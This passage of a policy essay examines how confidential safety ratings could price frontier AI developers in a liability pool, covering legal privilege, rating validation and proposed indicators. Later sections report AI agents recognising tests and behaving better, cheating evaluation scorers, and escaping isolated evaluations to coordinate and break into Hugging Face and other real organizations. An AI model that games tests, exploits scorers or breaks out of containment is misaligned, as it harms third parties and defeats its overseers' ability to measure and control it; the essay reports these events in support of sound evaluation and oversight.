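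Even a true privilege can fail to keep some records confidential. In 2004 Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to records of "adverse medical incidents", which overrode much of the state's protection for peer review. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use the federal Patient Safety Act to withhold records that Florida law required them to keep. Many federal courts have also declined to apply state peer review privileges to claims under federal law.

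### An AI rating that sets a contribution

None of these laws would cover a peer rating of an AI developer. The self-critical analysis privilege would be a poor substitute, partly because a peer rating is not self-analysis. Linking ratings to liability premiums would weaken the privilege claim further. If a developer must accept a rating to join the pool, the ratings will continue whether or not plaintiffs can read them, and the judges in *Dowling* found that kind of argument persuasive. The developer could still argue that employees will say less to raters if plaintiffs can obtain the ratings, but it would need a judge willing to create a privilege on that ground.

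In California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, a judge could not create a privilege for such ratings. LexPlug's *Cloud v. Superior Court* describes a woman who sought the affirmative action plans of Litton Industries, which she said had denied her a promotion because of her gender. The trial judge protected the plans from disclosure. The state's appeal court reversed in 1996 because, under California's evidence code, only legislation can create privileges. A federal court would normally follow the same rule if the victims' claims arose under California law.

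Involving lawyers would not protect a routine rating either. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications for the purpose of legal advice, and a rating team's purpose is to judge safety and set a price. A separate rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but an annual assessment is not prepared for that reason. If a lawyer did write a privileged memo about the developer's weaknesses, giving it to the pool would probably waive the privilege. Most federal appeals courts also reject "selective waiver", so a company that shows such a memo to a regulator cannot then withhold it from plaintiffs. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, but AI developers have no such exception.

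The insurance arrangement could reveal the grade. In federal lawsuits, a defendant must normally hand over any insurance agreement that might cover the judgment, without waiting for a request. If the pool counts as an insurer and its contract with a member states the member's relativity, or risk multiplier, the plaintiff could learn it at the start of the case. Even if the pool kept that number in a separate document, the plaintiff could subpoena the document.

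Banking offers an encouraging but partial precedent for confidential ratings. Federal examiners give each bank a confidential grade from 1 to 5, which affects what many banks pay for deposit insurance, and the law generally forbids a bank to reveal its grade. In court, a qualified privilege protects the examiners' opinions but not the facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. That privilege belongs to the government agency, so a private pool could not claim it for a report by another developer's staff.

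California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments that developers send to the state's emergency office from the state's public records law. It also lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The Act does not stop a plaintiff from demanding any of these documents from the developer, and it creates no privilege for peer ratings. No American statute on frontier AI appears to create one.

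In a serious lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers would therefore most likely see the report under a protective order, which limits who may read it, as in the Connecticut case. The public would not see it unless it became an exhibit at trial. The jury might not see all of it either, because a rater's written opinion can be hearsay. A judge could still admit the opinion for the narrower purpose of showing that the developer had received a warning.

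### Frankness against proof

INPO's officials and the judge in *Bredice* predicted that people who fear publication will say less. The soft wording of INPO's early reports fits this prediction, but courts have repeatedly based rulings on it without measuring the effect. A researcher could test it better in Florida, by comparing the change in the number of errors hospital staff reported after the 2004 amendment with the trend in states that kept their privileges.

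Confidentiality harms victims most when they must prove that a company was careless. Trout's no-fault rule for AI catastrophes would remove that burden. The Price-Anderson system nearly does so for the worst nuclear accidents by requiring operators to give up the defence that they were not at fault. Victims of an AI catastrophe would still have to prove that the developer's system caused the harm and how much they lost, but not that managers ignored a warning. A pool that pays without proof of fault would therefore have a much stronger case for a privilege than one that makes victims prove negligence. Even then, punitive damages could depend on what the managers knew.

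The public would still have an interest in seeing the ratings even if every victim received full compensation. Customers may want to know which developer's safeguards the raters distrust, and voters may want to know whether a regulator ignored a bad report. GAO raised this kind of concern about the safety notices that the NRC withheld.

### Protecting the report and publishing the grade

One compromise is to publish each developer's grade and give the written report a statutory privilege. The public would be warned of low grades, and employees could speak to raters without the report of what they said being used in a lawsuit. The statute would have to specify that sharing the report with the pool and a regulator does not waive the privilege. It would also have to keep existing records open to discovery, so that a developer could not give an embarrassing test result to the rating team and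 then claim that it was privileged.

However, a public grade would strengthen developers' motives for both leniency and sabotage. Publishing only the number of developers with each grade would not solve the problem in a small pool. If one of five members has a 4, journalists will try to find out which one, and the other four will be eager to say it isn't them.

The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, publishes its full reports on air accidents, but federal law bars lawyers from using them as evidence in claims for damages. Courts generally admit the investigators' factual findings and exclude the Board's conclusions about the cause. Victims can still use a report to work out what evidence they need. Publishing AI ratings on these terms would serve the public better than keeping them secret, but it would not help an employee who fears that her manager will recognize her criticism.

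A privilege for ratings should also require a developer that relies on its grade in court to produce the whole report. Otherwise, a company could tell a jury about its excellent grade while withholding the report's criticisms. Courts already prevent this with other privileges, under the principle that a party may not use a privilege as both a sword and a shield, and a statute could apply the same principle to ratings.

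## Whether safety ratings predict accidents

A grade is useful to the public, or to a pool that sets contributions by it, only if operators with better grades later have fewer or smaller accidents. Checking this is called outcome validation, and it is very hard because serious accidents are rare.

### A clean decade

Suppose 95 reactors run for ten years, or 950 reactor-years, without damage to any core. If each reactor has a chance *p* of core damage in a year, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)⁹⁵⁰. The highest rate that the record cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a decade only 5 percent of the time:

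(1 − *p*)⁹⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 950, or about 1 in 317 a year.

Ten years without an accident at 95 reactors therefore cannot rule out a risk 63 times the official 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000. Ruling out any risk above that estimate would take about 630 years without an accident at the same 95 reactors.

Comparing good plants with bad ones takes even more data. Suppose half the reactors have a good grade and half a bad one, and the badly graded half really are ten times as dangerous, with each reactor's risk of an accident at 1 in 2,000 a year instead of 1 in 20,000. There is still a 77 percent chance that neither half will have an accident in ten years. If one accident did happen, it would probably be at a badly graded reactor. But that would be true half the time even if the grades were meaningless, so one accident would be only weak evidence that the grades predict risk.

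Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns and near misses. If well-graded reactors averaged one shutdown every two years and badly graded ones averaged three in the same period, there would be about 24 shutdowns a year in the well-graded half of the fleet and 71 in the other half. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The method's weakness is that small events may not have the same causes as large ones.

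### What nuclear workers thought of their plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared workers' views of safety at their plants with how the plants performed. In the summer of 2010, a survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of all such sites. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They rated how much they agreed with statements on topics such as training, management and whether safety took priority over production.

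The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared them with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows seven of those measures. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
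| NRC findings about how the plant identifies and fixes problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Safety complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight in the Action Matrix | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Worker injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

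Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is probably real but modest. If survey scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.27 would mean that a site in the better half on the survey had a 59 percent chance of also being in the better half on shutdowns, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A correlation this weak might help an insurer with hundreds of customers, but a pool with five members could easily charge a higher premium to the wrong one.

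The timing also makes the results harder to interpret, because part of the 2010 record came before the survey and a recent shutdown may have lowered workers' opinion of their plant. The 2011 results avoid that problem, but a plant with many shutdowns one year may well have many the next. Morrow and colleagues did not report whether the survey predicted the 2011 results better than each plant's 2010 record would have. They call their findings exploratory and draw no conclusion about cause.

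Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third, Koves, for INPO, which also owns the survey data and maintains four of the performance measures. INPO has an interest in finding that culture matters, since its evaluators spend much of their time judging it. The paper does report the results that did not support the theory, including the one for injuries, the only measure with no significant link to the overall survey score in either year. A low injury rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a plant runs its reactor safely, which is a concern for any scheme that, like OSHA's, admits members partly on their injury rates.

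The survey is also not an INPO grade. No published study appears to compare the 1-to-5 grades with what later happened at the plants.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head of its reactor vessel. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) ranks this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes on top of the vessel and corroded the metal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the cavity went through all 165 millimetres of carbon steel, leaving only about 6 millimetres of stainless steel lining.

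Warning signs had appeared for years. In 1999 staff cleaned boric acid and corrosion deposits off the air coolers in the containment building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The deposits were reddish-brown, and the owner, FirstEnergy, thought the coolers themselves were rusting. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company later said that staff had noticed each problem but that "no collective significance was recognised".

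Davis-Besse's programme for controlling boric acid corrosion required both cleaning and inspection, but an NRC inspection team concluded that the plant had failed for years to carry it out effectively. A rater who checked only whether the programme existed would have given the plant the highest score.

The NRC did not do much better. It let the plant postpone a shutdown that was needed to check for cracked tubes. A task force later found that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to adequately review experience at other plants, and that the NRC's assessment of Davis-Besse had not considered all the available information.

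INPO's grade for Davis-Besse before the discovery of the corrosion does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot count the case as a success or a failure for the grades. INPO evaluated plants at least every two years or so, so at least one of its teams almost certainly visited between the trouble with the coolers and March 2002. Either the team missed the corrosion or its warnings did not lead anyone to find it.

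In 2004 INPO published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, probably partly in response. Some of the statements in the 2010 survey came from that document. The NRC changed its inspections and assessments to detect weak safety culture, as its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* describes.

The case also shows that the smaller events researchers count can miss a serious problem. The reactor kept running while the acid ate through its head, so a count of shutdowns might not have revealed the damage. A review of safety-culture research, which the NRC published, suggests that culture may matter most for such hidden errors in complex systems with many defences. If so, studies that rely on shutdowns may miss part of what a good evaluator can see.

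### Hospital accreditation and patient deaths

Hospitals allow a much larger test, because patients die in them every day. An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, can either pay a private body to accredit it or have a state agency inspect it. The largest private body, the Joint Commission, has more than 80 percent of the accreditation market.

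Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. They used 4.2 million Medicare admissions, mostly from 2014, for 15 common illnesses and six operations. They compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospital features such as size.

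| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of the hospital, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from illness was statistically significant by the usual threshold, but not by the stricter one the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. They concluded that accreditation was not meaningfully associated with mortality. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

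*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), a column published by the American College of Surgeons, draws a very different conclusion from the same numbers. It applies the gap of 0.4 percentage points to three million patients to get 12,000 fewer deaths. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on accreditation having caused the whole gap. The gap's margin of error also runs from 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the same calculation could give anything from 3,000 to 24,000 fewer deaths.

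The column's better argument is that the two groups of hospitals are hardly comparable. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals take the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how ill patients were on arrival, which would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are. Lam and colleagues point to an opposite bias, that hospitals with more money are more likely to seek accreditation and might have better results even without it. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Both groups were also inspected, so the comparison cannot show how uninspected hospitals would perform.

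Other research is more favourable to accreditation. The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. Several of the positive studies compared hospitals that met more of an accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. In Denmark, for example, fully accredited hospitals had lower death rates than partly accredited ones. Such comparisons are closer to what a graded safety rating does, and their results suggest that the degree of compliance is more informative than the certificate. However, well-funded hospitals may find it easier both to comply and to keep patients alive.

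A hospital's choice of accreditor seems to matter little for patient safety. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 1,043 large hospitals under two accreditors and found a difference in only one of 24 outcomes, about what chance would produce.

Barnett and others, cited by Lam and colleagues, studied the Joint Commission's unannounced hospital inspections. Patients admitted during the week of an inspection were less likely to die, but death rates then returned to their earlier level. The study compared each hospital with itself, so differences in size and wealth cannot explain the change. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were watching. A rating based on that week would reflect the hospital at its best, which is a reason to combine inspections with data from the rest of the year.

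### Which security controls predict cyber claims

Cyber insurers receive frequent claims, while nuclear insurers do not. The broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* divides the incident rate of companies without the control by the rate of companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without it had incidents twice as often.

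| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on users' administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests of staff | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

The ratio of 5.58 for hardening is large but uncertain, because only 4 percent of companies lacked it. If there were 1,000 companies and 2 percent of the hardened ones had an incident, the ratio would depend on four or five incidents among the other 40 companies. With only two incidents, it would fall to 2.5. The broker gives no margins of error for the ratios.

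How widely a company used a security control was more informative to insurers than whether it had the control. Insurers had treated multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, as one of the most important controls. Yet the ratios for three separate questions about it were 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, so on two of the questions, companies that answered yes did slightly worse than those that answered no. Companies that answered yes to all three did better, with a ratio of 1.44. A later study by the same broker found a similar pattern with software that monitors laptops and workstations. Each additional 25 percent of machines covered was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach, according to Shapefin.

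Some of these controls may predict incidents without preventing them. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly had a higher ratio than fixing critical ones quickly, although critical flaws are more dangerous. A company that promptly fixes even the lesser flaws is probably well run in other ways too. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that rehearse their response to a breach are less likely to be breached, even though a response plan mostly matters afterwards. The broker tested each control separately, so a company cannot multiply the ratios to work out its total risk.

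The companies described their own security, and they had a reason to exaggerate because insurers could refuse those with weak controls. Insurers' choices about which companies to cover may also have distorted the ratios. If an insurer accepts a company without multifactor authentication only when the rest of its security is excellent, insured companies that lack multifactor authentication will look unusually safe. That could help explain the two ratios below 1.

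Outside measurements avoid the problem of self-reporting. The security-rating company Bitsight scores organizations on data it collects itself. Its *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* presents a Marsh McLennan analysis linking Bitsight's measures to incidents at thousands of organizations. Bitsight sells the ratings, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

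Even a good predictor improves safety only if somebody acts on it. Talesh, in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), argues from interviews, observation and industry documents that insurers' security services reassure customers and the public but do little to improve security. This is compatible with the claims data, because an insurer can charge careless companies more without getting them to take more care.

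### How selection and successful warnings distort the tests

Most of the measures that have predicted failures, and fairly common ones at that, describe daily practice in some detail, such as what workers think of their own plant or how many machines a control covers. Certificates and yes-or-no answers have predicted failures less well, and nobody has shown that any of these measures predicts a catastrophe.

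As with OSHA's programme, a rating looks better than it is when safe operators are the ones who seek it. Comparing members only with one another can make it look worse than it is, because the worst operators are missing and the rest are too alike. For example, if a rating has a correlation of −0.45 with failures across an industry, but members' ratings are only half as spread out as the industry's, the correlation among members weakens to about −0.24. INPO avoids the self-selection problem because every American nuclear utility belongs, but that also leaves no unrated plants for comparison.

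A rating can also seem to predict accidents poorly because owners fix the problems it identifies. Suppose ten plants get a bad grade and would each have three shutdowns the following year if their owners did nothing, while well-graded plants have one each. Eight of the ten owners fix their problems and have one shutdown each. The badly graded plants then average 1.4 shutdowns, so the grade seems to predict little, although it was right about all ten. Peach Bottom might look like this in the data, since its bad evaluations eventually led to new managers and a safer plant. Researchers could allow for this by recording what each owner did after a bad grade, and by counting failures in the first weeks, before any repairs could take effect.

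## What a frontier AI safety rating can measure

A rater could look for evidence of a frontier developer's daily practice in its procedures, tests of its models, and the record of what has gone wrong. The table lists nine proposed indicators and what would earn a company the lowest and highest scores on each. Nobody has checked whether such scores predict AI accidents.

| Group | Indicator | Lowest score | Highest score |
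|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Safety framework | No written thresholds for dangerous abilities | Measurable thresholds, each tied to an action, which the company followed in its last three releases |
| Process | Security | Hired attackers copy a model unnoticed | The attackers fail, and staff notice them within a day |
| Process | Staffing | Models go out before safety staff finish their reviews | Staff finish every review before release, with time to repeat failed tests |
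| Process | Authority to halt a release | Nobody clearly has it | A named person or body has it, and records show that executives respect it |
| Tests | Dangerous abilities | No tests for a major risk, such as cyberattacks | Outside experts repeat the company's tests with the model's safeguards off |
| Tests | Misbehaviour | No tests, or frequent deception and rule-breaking | Very rare misbehaviour in thousands of realistic trials |
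| Outcomes | Incidents | A serious incident caused by a fault the company knew about | No serious incidents despite heavy use |
| Outcomes | Near misses | The company keeps no record | The company has already recorded nearly every near miss that an auditor finds |
| Outcomes | Time to detect and disclose | An outsider discovers the incident months later | The company detects it within a day and reports it within three |

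### Scoring what a company does

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect, but a company may not follow them, just as Davis-Besse did not fully follow its corrosion programme. A rater should therefore pick several recent releases and check the company's records to see whether staff followed the safety framework each time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that the thresholds in their safety frameworks are rarely quantitative. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to somebody building a weapon, it can decide for itself what counts as significant. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. If every member of a pool had such a clause,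 they could all relax their safeguards together without breaking their own rules. A rater should therefore give credit only for what a company will do whatever its rivals do.

The authority to halt a release is also hard to judge from outside. The institute's reviewers criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which body can stop a deployment independently of the executives. A rater with access to internal records could count how often the head of safety asked for a delay and how often she got one. If she asked five times in a year and executives overruled her four times, her written authority has little effect in practice. If she never asked for one, the rater would have to interview her staff to find out whether she saw no need for a delay or had given up on getting one.

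A headcount of safety staff would encourage companies to relabel other employees as safety staff. An engineer who teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may also be making it more pleasant to use, and could count as either safety or product staff. The dates on which safety reviews finished and models were released are harder to fake.

To test security, a rater could hire a team to try to steal a model's weights, the numbers from training that a thief would need to run the model. The cyber insurance data suggest that the rater should also ask what share of the company's machines each control covers, since a control that protects 60 percent of them leaves the rest exposed.

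### Scoring tests and outcomes

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities means that the model could do more harm and the company needs stronger safeguards, not that the company is careless. The rating should depend on how hard the company looked for dangerous abilities and what it did when it found them. Testers often have to work to bring out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. If a company does this badly, a dangerous model will look harmless, and a rating based only on the test score would reward the company.

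A human uplift trial, one of the more informative tests, measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run one for the flagship models in the index.

Clean test results, like a clean accident record, cannot rule out rare failures. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A company whose agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) perform a million tasks a day could then see misbehaviour in up to 3,000 of them.

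A rater should divide a company's incident count by how much its models are used. For example, one incident in a million hours of agents' work is five times the rate of two incidents in ten million hours.

A rating should not deduct points for each near miss a company reports, because the company will report fewer. An auditor could instead search a random sample of the company's logs. If she finds 20 near misses and the company had already recorded 15 of them, the company gets credit for catching 75 percent. This rewards the company for looking for near misses, regardless of how many it finds.

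*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. For less serious ones, it proposes a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. It also suggests that insurers use test scores in pricing as a partial substitute for claims data, which will lag behind such fast-changing technology. The proposal covers businesses that use AI agents, where claims may soon be common. A pool for catastrophes would have fewer claims to price from, so it would have to rely much more on test scores.

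### Why a good test score can mislead

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. If its successor also breaks its rules in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but recognises 96 percent of tests, they will measure 0.2 percent. The company would appear to have cut misbehaviour by four-fifths, although the rate in ordinary tasks had not changed.

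A model may behave differently when it is being tested, as hospital staff seem to do when accreditors visit. A rater can check for this by comparing test results with a sample of the model's ordinary work, where the company's privacy commitments allow it. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests.

Scores also depend on how testers treat cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 without cheating, gets credit for 20 more by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if the testers count cheating as success, 50 percent if they count it as failure, and 62.5 percent if they exclude the 20 tasks where it cheated.

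METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied depending on how it counted the model's cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. A pool should require raters to report the result under each way of counting and to score cheating separately, since a model that cheats on a test may also break rules in its ordinary work.

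### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition of its index uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence on each of the nine companies, mostly from public sources, and sent them a 35-question survey. Five replied. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

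The table gives the results for four American developers, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
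| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades vary more between companies than INPO's grades do between nuclear plants, although the top three companies are close together. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts had graded every area, about three of them could have closed that gap by each raising a single grade one step. OpenAI's overall grade is listed as a C+ in one line of the institute's report, which contradicts the report's table.

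The index was built to inform the public, and some of what it measures has little to do with the chance of an accident. Information sharing counts as much as risk assessment, and a company's score for it depends partly on whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute says it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models, because they rarely disclose it, and it had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

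The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so it is hard to tell how much they disagreed. A C could mean that they all gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Their published comments differ somewhat. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of such reports could mean that a company treats its critics well or that they are afraid to speak.

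Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some force for indicators such as monitoring, because a developer cannot monitor a copy running on somebody else's computer, but less for governance or whistleblowing, where Mistral also got an F. Chinese companies are also difficult to rate, because they tend to follow government standards, while American companies publish voluntary commitments. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation so they could account for this.

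### Audits with access to company records

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a way around the index's dependence on public information. Independent auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They could inspect the models' internals, read governance records and interview staff. Companies could protect trade secrets, for example by showing some material to only a few of the auditors and only on company premises.

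The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors would see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, according to the proposal.

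An assurance level is different from a safety grade. Auditors could conclude from a thorough level 2 audit that a company is dangerous, or find nothing wrong in a level 1 audit because they saw too little. A pool would therefore need to record both the grade and the audit's assurance level. The *AI Safety Index* would probably not reach even level 1, since its experts mostly judged public documents. No company has a grade under the auditing proposal, so the accuracy of its grades is untested.

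### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a working certification scheme for individual AI agents, not for the developers of frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance start-up where Trout works, launched it in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. An agent either meets the standard or does not, with no grades in between.

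According to Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, AIUC helps the customer fix any gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as leaking data or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. The auditor then decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm, says auditors review the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC's own tests use thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats its tests every three months, and the audit is annual.

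Auditors therefore see material that the Future of Life Institute's experts do not. But the customer chooses and pays the auditor, much as a shipowner chooses a classification society. The customer also decides which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 does not define what an agent is. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies that charge the companies they rate.

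AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they certify caused losses. NEIL has the same reason to want accurate grades. The argument is stronger the more of each loss AIUC would bear itself. If a partner insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned mainly fees and commission, a lenient certificate would cost it much less.

A frontier pool that hired AIUC would have another conflict of interest to manage, because one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the accountants' body that once ran peer reviews of audit firms, to offer a joint certification of the business risks of AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

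### The incidents of July 2026

The evidence that experts used for the *AI Safety Index* ended on June 3, and *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the results on July 7. Four days later, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills began to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

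Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI would score poorly for detection on the scale proposed above because the victim went public first.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April and that a malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the first of these evaluations.

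Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall grades in the index. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it tested its models for a wider range of dangers. But a company can run many hacking evaluations without containing them properly, and the index covered the testing more than the containment. The experts did warn that companies were neglecting the risks of using models internally before release. OpenAI reported that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

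The index also shows how secrecy can protect a company's grade. Anthropic received a B- for current harms, which covers its record of safety incidents. Some of the evaluations that led to the break-ins began before the evidence cutoff, but the experts could not consider them because Anthropic had not yet disclosed them.

Anthropic and OpenAI could look worse than others partly because they have more capable models, run more tests and disclosed what they found, so their records do not show that better grades lead to more break-ins. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills cannot have an agent escape from such a test, and a weaker model is less likely to succeed if it tries. A company that does not search its logs may never learn what its agents did.

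It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI did worse, since more organizations were attacked in Anthropic's case and more agents were involved in OpenAI's. Adding Google DeepMind (graded C) and Meta (D+) would give only four companies. Even if somebody could rank all four by the severity of their incidents, and the order matched their grades perfectly, a random order would match as well one time in 24. The ranking would also depend on how much each company had chosen to reveal.

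A pool could learn more from the causes of these incidents than from their number. At both companies, an evaluation reached real systems outside the company. A rater could test for this by placing a harmless target outside the supposedly sealed environment. The rater would then check whether an agent can reach the target and how long the staff take to notice.

### How long a rating should last

By the time the *AI Safety Index* came out, both leading companies had moved on to newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. Companies' overall grades also change quickly. Five of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in December 2025 had a different grade by July. Some of those grades may have changed because the institute changed its method, adding two indicators and one expert.

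Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows by about 70 percent in three months, eightfold in a year, and 64-fold in the two years between INPO evaluations. A nuclear plant's reactor changes little in that time, but an AI company may replace its main product several times.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they no longer do. It does not set a standard lifetime, but a pool could start with these limits:

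| Part of the rating | Longest life | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | 3 months | A new model, new tools for an old one, or weaker safeguards |
| Security | 6 months | A theft, a break-in or a major change of systems |
| Framework, staffing and authority to halt | 12 months | A weaker framework, or the departure of the person who can halt a release |
| Outcomes | 1 month | A serious incident |

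The overall grade should last no more than three months, and a company could renew it by repeating the tests and updating its incident record. This resembles AIUC-1's combination of quarterly tests and annual audits. New tests should also begin when a company starts using a new model internally, even if it never releases the model, because one of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was internal. The company's grade would be provisional until those tests are finished.

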